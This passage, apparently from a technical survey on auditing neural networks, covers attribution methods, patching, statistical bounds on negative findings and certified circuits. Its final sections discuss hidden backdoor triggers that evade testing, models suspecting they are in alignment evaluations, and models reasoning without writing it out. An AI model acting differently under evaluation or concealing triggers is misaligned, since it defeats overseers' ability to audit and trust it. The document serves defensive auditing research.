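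The auditor can also apply the search for invariances to ROAR. The final accuracy depends on the altered images and their labels, so the original model affects it only through the choice of pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the two features are independent fair coins and the label equals the first coin. Suppose a model uses only the second coin. A faithful map marks that coin, ROAR removes it, and the new classifier predicts the label perfectly from the first. The faithful map therefore gets the worst possible score, while a map that always marks the first coin, whatever the model does, gets the best.

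Song and colleagues then tried blurring real heat maps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. For ROAD, a later variant meant to correct other biases, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small.

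ROAR rewards smooth shapes even when they contain no information. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the new classifier with 71% accuracy, because neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. Deleting a random rectangle of the same area reduced accuracy to 28%. Part of the improvement from blurring may still come from making existing information easier to use, for example by averaging out noise so that the right region stands out.

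Song and colleagues warn that the problem extends to other tests that remove or perturb parts of the input. It could therefore affect the blurring experiments in which Guided Backpropagation and LRP outperformed gradients. An auditor can check any such benchmark by submitting random rectangles alongside the real maps and seeing where the rectangles rank.

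## Choosing among activation, gradient and variance measures

A score can detect every planted mechanism in a test and still be wrong for an audit. Each audit question implies a particular meaning of "irrelevant", and that meaning determines which measure to use, as three common questions show.

### Does the model encode a protected attribute?

Suppose an auditor asks whether a lending model's activations encode the applicant's sex. This is a question about association, so the relevant sense is marginal irrelevance, with sex in place of the output. A linear probe that predicts sex from the activations is a suitable measure. If it succeeds on new applicants, the activations encode sex.

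If a linear probe fails to find the attribute, the model may still encode it in a non-linear form. A more flexible probe can find such encodings, but its success is weaker evidence that the model uses the attribute. If the application form reveals the applicant's sex and the early layers preserve what is on the form, a flexible enough probe will recover the applicant's sex whether or not the model uses it. The auditor should therefore choose the type of probe in advance and report it with the result. A small share of activation variance is not evidence against encoding, for the reasons given in the section on variance.

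Other fairness questions need other measures. Raskutti and colleagues treat the search for proxies as a test of conditional irrelevance, with the attribute as the outcome to predict. A postcode is then a proxy for ethnicity if it adds information about ethnicity beyond the other features. The test misses duplicates, such as a postcode and a neighbourhood code that always match, because neither adds information beyond the other.

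Whether the model uses what it encodes is a causal question, so the auditor has to intervene on the model, for example by patching. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) patches whole layers to locate sensitive attributes and takes an effect near zero to mean that the component is not on a causal path. That conclusion is too strong if a backup component can take over when the first is patched.

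Some researchers delete the direction that a probe found and check whether the model's accuracy drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion does not remove the attribute. A new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

Deleting the direction used by a perfect linear probe can leave the attribute easy to read. Suppose the attribute is $a=\pm1$ and the activation is $(a+n,\;n)$, where $n$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives $a$ exactly. Deleting the probe's direction leaves both numbers equal to $a/2+n$, so a new probe can still recover the sign of $a$ with an error rate below one in a million.

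Jiang repeatedly deleted directions and compared the damage with that from deleting random ones. Representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to carry most of the task. An auditor should therefore refit the probe before drawing conclusions from a small drop in accuracy, though even this check covers only linear encodings.

### Would removing this component change the model's behaviour?

This question is about an intervention. For a single named component, the auditor can perform that intervention instead of estimating its effect from correlations or gradients.

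*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a successful patch can bypass the model's natural computation by moving information into a normally dormant part of the activation. This matters more for claims about how the unmodified model works than for questions about what removal would do.

A component whose removal has no effect may still matter as a backup. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, Gong and colleagues ablated the three main name-mover heads, and the score difference between the right and wrong names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

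The best score computed on the intact network ranked a true backup above another head 66.5% of the time. Ablation effects remeasured after removing the main heads did so 94% of the time, as reported earlier, and gradient estimates remeasured the same way reached about 94%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from remeasuring after the main heads were removed, rather than from the choice between ablation and gradients.

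### Does any rare input switch on a different behaviour?

Irrelevance here means global functional irrelevance, which covers all inputs, including those nobody has collected. The choice of inputs therefore matters more than the choice of score.

An auditor who has an example of the trigger can patch between prompts with and without it. If the trigger is rare in the audit data, the auditor should record each component's largest activation and largest estimated effect, because averages and variance shares dilute rare events. If the trigger never occurs in the data, the auditor has to search for new inputs, for example by having the model write the user's messages, which worked well in AuditBench.

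Plain gradients can guide the search for inputs that activate silent units. Suppose a unit $h$ is zero on every audit input and the output contains the term $5h$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is 5, but attribution patching between audit inputs gives zero. A backward pass already computes this gradient, so the auditor can list the silent units that would change the output if they fired, then look for inputs that activate them. The list will include many harmless units, and it will omit units that affect the output only above a threshold. For example, if the output contains $5\max(0,h-1)$ instead, the gradient at $h=0$ is zero.

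### What fourteen methods guarantee

Raskutti and colleagues classify fourteen methods by the sense of irrelevance each targets and by what the theory guarantees for it. The guarantees assume unlimited data unless stated otherwise.

| Method | What it measures | Sense of irrelevance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | linear association with the outcome | marginal | one-way |
| Mutual information | any association with the outcome | marginal | exact |
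| Generalised covariance measure (GCM) | covariance left after predicting feature and outcome from the other features | conditional | one-way |
| Knockoffs | whether a feature beats a synthetic copy of itself | conditional | limit on the rate of false discoveries, even in finite samples |
| Lasso | coefficient in a sparse linear regression | linear model | correct selection if the linear model is right |
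| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | rise in loss after refitting without the feature | predictive risk | exact |
| MinShap | smallest contribution over all subsets of the other features | conditional, risk-based | exact if a feature that adds nothing to one subset adds nothing to larger ones |
| Risk-based Shapley | average reduction in loss over subsets | predictive risk | none |
| Mean decrease in impurity | how well splits on the feature sort outcomes in decision trees | unclear | none |
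| Causal Shapley | average effect of interventions over subsets | causal | one-way |
| Integrated Gradients | slope added up along a path | functional, on the path | one-way |
| Saliency map | size of the slope at one input | functional, local | one-way |
| Partial dependence | average prediction as the feature varies | flatness of that average | exact |
| Accumulated local effects | local slopes averaged over typical values of the other features | functional, averaged | one-way |

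None of the four exact methods can establish that a model never uses a feature. Mutual information, LOCO and MinShap measure how informative the feature is about the outcome, and partial dependence measures only how the model's average prediction changes with the feature. The total Sobol index comes closer when the inputs are independent.

### Which methods missed what

Raskutti and colleagues then tested eleven methods on ten artificial mechanisms. Each dataset had 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were independent noise. They measured failure as the share of a method's total importance that went to irrelevant features. The results below are for 500 samples.

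Correlation, Lasso and GCM rely on linear association, so they missed quadratic effects, as in the earlier parabola example. LOCO detected them because it refits a flexible model.

More methods missed interactions. In the datasets built from products and XOR-like rules, no feature has an effect of its own on average, so correlation and Lasso could not detect the interactions. LOCO could have detected them in principle, but the models it fitted did not learn them well enough. GCM also missed them, and more data would not help it with products of independent features, because the covariance it measures is exactly zero. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero because its minimum includes subsets without the feature's partner, where the feature adds nothing.

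Methods that measure what a feature adds had trouble with redundant pairs. When two nearly identical features both entered the formula, dropping one barely raised the loss, so LOCO scored them no higher than noise. Lasso kept one feature from each pair and set the other's coefficient to zero. In a related dataset, where each useful feature had an unused near-copy, MinShap again scored every feature zero.

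Integrated Gradients, permutation importance (how much shuffling a feature's values worsens the model's performance) and the variance of the partial-dependence curve flagged the same features in every dataset. They detected quadratic effects and interactions, and they credited both features in redundant pairs.

Partial dependence succeeds on products even though its curve for a product of independent, zero-mean features should be flat. This is probably because of sampling error. With 500 samples, the other feature's average typically differs from zero by about 0.045, which tilts the curve slightly. Given the coefficient of 3 in the formula, the tilted curve has about 0.07% of the output's variance. The researchers applied the method to the true formula, in which the noise features score exactly zero, so even a tiny score for the right features counts as a perfect result. An auditor using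 any ordinary cut-off would have discarded the right features.

The methods also disagreed on real data. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two types of tumour using 300 molecular measurements on each of 461 samples. Integrated Gradients rated the protein beta-catenin highly, but knockoffs did not detect that it added information beyond the other measurements. For one microRNA, knockoffs did detect added information, but Integrated Gradients gave it a low rating. MinShap gave zero to all 300 measurements, which were strongly correlated with one another. Integrated Gradients and knockoffs may both be right, since Integrated Gradients describes the classifier's response and knockoffs describe what a measurement adds.

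### Combining scores with different blind spots

Let $B(S)$ be the set of blind spots of a score $S$. An auditor who looks at several scores fails on a pair only if every score fails on it:

$$B(S_1,\dots,S_k)=B(S_1)\cap\dots\cap B(S_k).$$

Adding a score never enlarges this set of shared blind spots, but it may not shrink it either. Correlation, the difference in class means and the coefficient of a one-feature probe are always zero in the same cases, so using all three is no better than using one. Similarly, in the simulations above, agreement between Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence was closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

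An auditor should choose scores that fail for different reasons. If three scores each miss 20% of mechanisms and their failures are independent, together they miss only 0.8%, but if they all fail on the same mechanisms, together they still miss 20%.

The auditor should follow up a component if any one score flags it. Averaging the ranks would hide components that only one score detects. For example, a component that ranks 1st on one score and 900th and 950th on two others has an average rank of 617. Following up every flag produces more false alarms, however. If each score wrongly flags 5% of components and their errors are independent, three scores together wrongly flag about 14%.

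The table below compares one measure from each family. "Missed" means the measure gives the same result as for a model without the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Correlation with output | Attribution patching | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic effect | missed | seen | seen |
| Product of two independent features | missed | seen | seen |
| On/off switch, flat around both levels | seen | missed | seen |
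| Use of one of two identical features | missed | seen | depends on the version |
| Severe effect on one input in a million | depends on the sample | depends on the sample | depends on sample and cut-off |
| Backup that is idle on all audit inputs | missed | missed | missed |
| Trigger that never occurs in the audit | missed | missed | missed |

Correlation and attribution patching together detect the first four mechanisms, although each misses at least one of them. All the measures in the table miss the last two mechanisms, so combining them would not help. The auditor has to change the network's state to detect a backup, and change the inputs to detect an absent trigger.

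### What each measure costs

The costs below are for one prompt, or for one pair of prompts where the method needs a reference.

| Measure | Compute |
|---|---|
| Activation scores | one forward pass for all components |
| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |
| GradDrop | one more backward pass per layer |
| Activation patching | one forward pass per component |
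| Before-and-after ablation to find backups | two forward passes per candidate, plus two shared ones |
| Second-order correction | about three times a backward pass per component |
| Total Sobol index | one forward pass per component for each sampled input |

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one long prompt in Chinchilla. Patching them one at a time would take about eight and a half years at a tenth of a second per pass.

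For a single component, Zhang and Wang's second-order correction takes more compute than patching the component, which gives the exact answer in one forward pass. The correction therefore saves compute only when it handles all components together, and that version mixes interactions between components into the scores.

Zhang and Wang also report that correcting only the components with high reliability scores gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The 28% seems to exclude the computation of the reliability scores. Each score already contains the curvature term, so anyone who has computed the scores can make the single-step correction with no extra computation.

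Guided-AP uses exact patches to improve the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP therefore patches a sample of components drawn from all ranks, shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the rest of the compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same compute only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

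The sample may be more useful to an auditor than the shift. The shift adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which leaves their order unchanged, so it does little to single out a component whose effect the gradient underestimates. The sample includes some components with gradient estimates near zero, and patching them gives their true effects.

The method learns a separate correction for each component from many prompts of the same task. These corrections reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75 to 79%. The researchers estimate that within a few thousand prompts, the method saves more computation than it takes to learn the corrections.

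### A screening order

These costs and blind spots suggest the following order for an auditor who has access to the weights and no particular component in mind.

1. **Choose the inputs.** Include prompts written or generated to elicit the behaviour, because no later step can make up for a trigger that never occurs.
2. **Record activations.** Use high scores to add candidates, but do not use low scores to remove any. List the units that never fired separately.
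3. **Run attribution patching in both directions.** Recompute the softmax for attention queries and keys, and keep each component's largest effect as well as its average. The same backward passes supply the slopes of the silent units.
4. **Patch the candidates.** Include every component that any score ranked highly, and a random sample of those that all scores ranked low. Patch whole layers directly, since there are few of them and Kramár and colleagues are less sure that gradients approximate such large changes well. If a feature is either on or off, patch it from each state to the other.
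5. **Remove the main components and repeat step 3.** Components whose estimated effects grow are possible backups. Patch or ablate them while the main components are still missing.
6. **Compute variance shares last.** A total Sobol index takes about as many runs as patching every component on every sampled input, so save it for a short list of features that the auditor can vary independently.

An auditor who already knows which component to examine can start at step 4. One who only wants to know whether the model encodes an attribute needs only the recordings from step 2 and a probe.

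## What a negative finding can guarantee

An auditor who follows this screening order and finds nothing suspicious can at most report that no component in a named set has an effect above a stated size, on a named distribution of inputs, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. This does not show that the mechanism is absent, because every score has blind spots and nobody has tested every input.

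For example, an auditor might write that patching any single neuron in layers 10 to 20 changes the log-probability of the correct answer by less than 0.05 on average. The same statement would include the set of medical questions used, the confidence level of 99%, and the assumption behind the calculation that the effects of separate patches are approximately additive.

### What each part of the claim does

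Leaving out any part makes the claim look stronger than the evidence for it.

| Part left out | What a reader may wrongly think the audit ruled out |
|---|---|
| Set of components | a mechanism in a layer that nobody patched |
| Size of effect | any effect at all, however small |
| Distribution | a mechanism that acts only on other kinds of input |
| Confidence | an unlucky sample |
| Assumptions | a mechanism that violates them, such as two components that back each other up |

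The size matters because small effects can accumulate. If 1,000 components each change the output by 0.04, each is below a limit of 0.05, but patching all of them could change the output by 40.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example of why the distribution matters. Inhibiting a learned feature that responds to the word "green" made no difference when researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The finding that this feature has no effect on the answer therefore holds for only the first of these prompts.

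The idea for the second prompt came from looking at which later features this one feeds into, many of which concern hex codes. An auditor can check downstream connections in the same way to look for inputs on which an apparently idle component would matter, but this helps only modestly. In one test, a language model had to pick, from groups of three to five similar features, the one whose inhibition would change an answer. Its average rank for the right feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, improved from 0.457 to 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections.

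Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions it covers, and the set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. In an audit, these explanations are the known blind spots. In their refusal example, an edit that changes how often a model refuses supports a claim about the tested conditions, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An edit that leaves the refusal rate unchanged also supports a claim about only the tested conditions.

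The assumptions needed for a guarantee depend on the method. The Poincaré bound limits an input's share of the output variance only if the input distribution has no gaps. Attribution patching needs a different argument, because its estimates have no general error bound that an auditor can compute.

### A confidence bound on missed components

Kramár and colleagues provide such an argument with a diagnostic for AtP*. The auditor measures the effects of the $K$ components with the highest AtP* scores by patching each one individually. The diagnostic then puts an upper limit on the effect of the remaining components.

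Patching the remaining components one at a time would take too many runs, so each run patches a random subset of them. Every component enters the subset independently with probability $q$, and each run also draws a random pair of prompts. For component $n$, let $\bar i_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain it and $\bar i_-$ the average effect of those that do not. The difference estimates the component's own effect:

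$$d_n=\bar i_+-\bar i_- .$$

Its standard error follows from the standard deviations $s_\pm$ and the numbers of runs $m_\pm$ in the two groups:

$$s_n=\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{m_+}+\frac{s_-^2}{m_-}} .$$

A statistical test usually starts from the null hypothesis that there is no effect, and looks for evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that component $n$ has a true average effect of at least $\theta$, in either direction. The auditor wants to reject this hypothesis, because it says that the audit missed something large. A one-sided Welch test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, uses the statistic

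$$t_n=\frac{\theta-|d_n|}{s_n}.$$

A large $t_n$ means that an estimate as small as $d_n$ would be surprising if the true effect were $\theta$.

Suppose the estimated difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01. For $\theta=0.05$ the statistic is 3, and an estimate this small would occur only about 0.1% of the time. The auditor can reject an effect of that size. For $\theta=0.03$ the statistic is 1 and the probability is 16%, so an effect of 0.03 remains plausible. The smallest $\theta$ that the auditor can reject at 99% confidence is

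$$0.02+2.33\times0.01\approx0.043 .$$

The factor 2.33 is the 99% point of the normal distribution, which is an accurate approximation when there are many runs. The bound would be 0.033 at 90% confidence and 0.051 at 99.9%.

The bound for the whole set is the largest of the individual bounds:

$$\theta^*=\max_n\big(|d_n|+t_{0.99}\,s_n\big).$$

The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, even when testing thousands of components. If some component has an effect of at least $\theta$, the auditor can reach the wrong conclusion only by rejecting the hypothesis for that component, which happens at most 1% of the time.

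Noise still inflates the bound, because the maximum tends to select an estimate with a large error. With 100,000 components that have no effect, roughly independent errors and a standard error of 0.01, the largest estimate will typically be around 0.045, which puts the bound at about 0.068. More runs lower the bound. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $q=0.1$, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 1,100 runs, and halving it requires four times as many. Each run contributes to the estimate for every component, so the number of components affects the runs needed for a given standard error only indirectly, through the noise from larger subsets.

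Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on components outside the top 1,024. On a single pair of prompts, one of these components had a sizeable effect, and the bound settled near the true size of that effect fairly early. Over a distribution of prompt pairs, no missed component had a large effect, and the bound kept falling as the runs accumulated. Running the diagnostic over the distribution took far less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair. The stated confidence no longer holds if an auditor stops as soon as the bound looks good, so it is best to fix the number of runs in advance.

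### Where the bound can fail

The calculation assumes that the effect of patching a subset is approximately the sum of the individual effects. Suppose that patching $a$ alone raises the output by 1, but patching $a$ when $b$ is already patched lowers it by 1. The expected difference for $a$ is then

$$(1-q)\cdot1+q\cdot(-1)=1-2q .$$

With $q=\tfrac12$ this is zero, so the diagnostic would miss the effect. With $q=0.1$ it is 0.8. Kramár and colleagues show that the bias is proportional to $q$ in a simple model of interactions. This is a reason to patch small subsets, although each component then appears in fewer runs.

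Interactions can also help the auditor. In the redundant model $\max(a,b)$, patching either component alone has no effect, but the patched subsets sometimes contain both, so the estimate for each component has size $q$, or 0.1 in the example. With three redundant components, the size falls to $q^2=0.01$. Interactions don't help reveal a backup for one of the top $K$ components, because the diagnostic leaves those components intact in every run.

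The test also assumes that the averages are approximately normal. Kramár and colleagues inspected the effects and found that they tended not to be skewed. They suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, as a slower but safer alternative. Both methods can miss rare effects. Suppose a component changes the output by 100 on one prompt pair in a thousand and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.1, but 500 runs will probably not include that pair, and the bound could easily be below 0.1.

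Even a correct bound limits only the average effect, so the effect on a few prompts could still be large.

### The rule of three

For rare behaviour, it is better to bound how often something happens than how large it is on average. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ independent prompts and the behaviour never appears. If its true probability per prompt is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes the chance 5%:

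$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

By the rule of three, an auditor who tests 100,000 prompts and never sees the behaviour can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than 3 prompts in 100,000. That may not be very reassuring, because a service that answers ten million similar prompts a day could still show the behaviour almost 300 times daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million prompts without the behaviour at 95% confidence, and 4.6 million at 99%.

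The same formula applies to a neuron that never fired during the audit. It bounds how often the neuron fires, but not what happens when it does.

The trials have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts made from 50 templates with 200 variations each may contain little more information than 50 prompts, in which case the bound is about 6% instead of 0.03%. The auditor must also recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If the detector catches each occurrence with probability $s$, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so a detector that catches one in five needs five times as many prompts for the same bound. Auditors can estimate $s$ from planted examples, but natural ones may be harder to detect.

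Finally, $p$ is a probability under the audit distribution. If real use never makes any input more than $w$ times as likely as it was in the audit, the rate in real use is at most $3w/n$. With $w=100$ and $n=100{,}000$, that is 0.3%. An adversary need not stay within any such $w$. For example, a model might misbehave after a secret phrase of four words, each from a list of 10,000. There are $10^{16}$ such phrases, so a million random ones have a one in ten billion chance of including the right one. The auditor's bound would be correct, but somebody who knew the phrase could still trigger the behaviour every time.

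A negative finding cannot guarantee for every model that no trigger exists, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a model can contain a trigger that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

### Testing against the right alternative

Both bounds treat an audit result as a statistical estimate with a margin of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that all interpretability findings should be treated this way. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a set of parameters inferred from records of the network's computation, state the uncertainty, and test the explanation against specific rival accounts of what the network computes.

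The simplest comparison is with the randomised network discussed earlier. In the paper's test of probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls it "a very low bar", because the main problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same computation. The explanation a researcher finds then depends on incidental choices of data and settings, and different explanations can predict different results for new inputs.

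It is easy to get the choice of rival backwards for a negative finding. People often report that a component had "no significant effect", meaning that the data are compatible with zero effect, but the data may also be compatible with many other effect sizes. The table uses a 99% upper bound for two components.

| Estimated effect | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | Upper bound |
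|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | no | 0.067 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | yes | 0.005 |

If an effect of 0.05 would be worrying, the auditor can clear the second component but not the first, although a conventional test would give the opposite result. Noise in an experiment makes "no significant effect" a more likely result, but it also raises the upper bound. Clearing a component by its upper bound is therefore harder when the data are noisy, as it should be.

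The list of important components may also be unstable. Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times for each of three language models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and reran the whole circuit-discovery procedure each time. They also varied the wording of prompts, the type of patch and the way of averaging scores. Nearly every change produced noticeably different circuits, and the gradient approximations added further noise.

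The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an overlap of $60/140\approx0.43$. An auditor may mistake a component's absence from one circuit for its absence from the model. If a component appears in 40% of the resampled circuits, a single run has a 60% chance of leaving it out. Reporting the union of all the circuits would be safer, but it would leave more candidates to check.

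### Circuits with formal guarantees

Two papers from February 2026 replace parts of this statistical argument with proofs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with instability. It takes any circuit-discovery algorithm, runs it on many randomly altered copies of the dataset, and decides on each component according to how often the algorithm selects it. The decision is provably the same for every dataset within a certain number of edits of the original.

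A simplified version shows why. Suppose each copy keeps each example independently with probability 0.2, and a component is included if the algorithm selects it in more than half of the copies. Replacing one example affects only the fifth of copies that keep it. A component selected in 80% of the copies must still be selected in at least 60%, so it remains included. After two replacements the guaranteed minimum is 44%, which is below half, so the certificate no longer applies.

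This guarantee is about the algorithm's decision. If the algorithm relies on a score with a blind spot, it may leave out the same important component on every copy, and the certificate will show the omission as perfectly stable.

The other paper proves something about the network itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that match the full model on every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a set of examples. Let $f_C$ be the model with every component outside the circuit $C$ fixed at a constant value. They require

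$$\lVert f_C(z)-f(z)\rVert\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

Sampling cannot prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a region of inputs, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then give it to a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. A second kind of guarantee applies to a fixed input, while the components outside the circuit can take any combination of values that some input in a region would produce.

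These proofs have no confidence level, and they cover all the excluded components at once. On vision models standard in verification research, the certified circuits kept their guarantee across the region, while very small changes to the input broke the agreement of circuits found by sampling. These models are far smaller than current language models.

Being outside a certified circuit is still not the same as having no effect. Hadad and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a network of six components whose outputs combine by XOR:

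$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0 .$$

The full network computes $x_2$. So do several smaller circuits, and which one a search returns depends on what it means by "minimal".

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1,\dots,v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
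| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ matches the model exactly on every input and does not contain $v_1$. This proof supports the claim that the behaviour does not need $v_1$. An auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that $v_1$ is unimportant, because $v_1$ reproduces the whole function by itself, and flipping it in the full network flips the output.

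Stronger forms of minimality also require more verifier checks. For a network with 10,000 components, a binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about 14 checks, while an exhaustive search for a locally minimal one can need up to about 100 million.

The guarantee is also limited to the region the proof covers. It can be absolute there and still exclude the inputs that worry the auditor most. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the proof covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, it doesn't cover a watermark that turns ten pixels from black to white.

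### How developers and evaluators word their findings

People who work on large language models rarely make quantified negative claims. They are more likely to warn against relying on a clean result. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) considers it extremely hard to prove rigorously that a model has no deception circuits, because an auditor could always have missed them. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but writes that "failure to do so tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this line with approval in *Whatever the Odds*.

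How little it tells us depends on the detection rate. If a method flags a share $d$ of bad models and a share $f$ of good ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is bad by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

If the prior probability is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a clean result lowers the probability to only 8.6% when the detection rate is 20%, but to 1.2% when it is 90%. In a blind spot, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate ($d=f$), so the probability stays at 10%. Nanda's remark is therefore right for the detection rates that many tools have on hard cases, but not for a method with a high, well-tested detection rate.

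One reader of Nanda's post suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, including any deception circuit hidden in it. A certified circuit would allow this on a small scale. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the small parts of models that they address.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking complete understanding and towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie some of the company's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

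The evaluators are similarly cautious. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. These statements are honest, but a reader can't tell from them which effects or behaviours a particular audit ruled out.

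UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This matters for the choice of distribution because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't, and so may its components.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much a model's suspicion of being tested weakens a negative finding. An audit that finds no failures in 10,000 prompts normally supports an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the model suspected a test on 96% of those prompts but rarely does so in ordinary use, only the other 400 resemble ordinary use, and they support a bound of 0.75%, which is 25 times weaker. The weaker bound may be too pessimistic, since considering the possibility of a test doesn't prove that the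 model acted on it. It may also be too optimistic, since the 400 prompts that raised no suspicion are probably the least alarming ones in the audit.

An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing prompts from records of real use, and by reporting separate results for the prompts on which the model voiced no suspicion. Separate reporting works only if the model puts its suspicions into words. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model may be suspicious in some of these cases without saying so.
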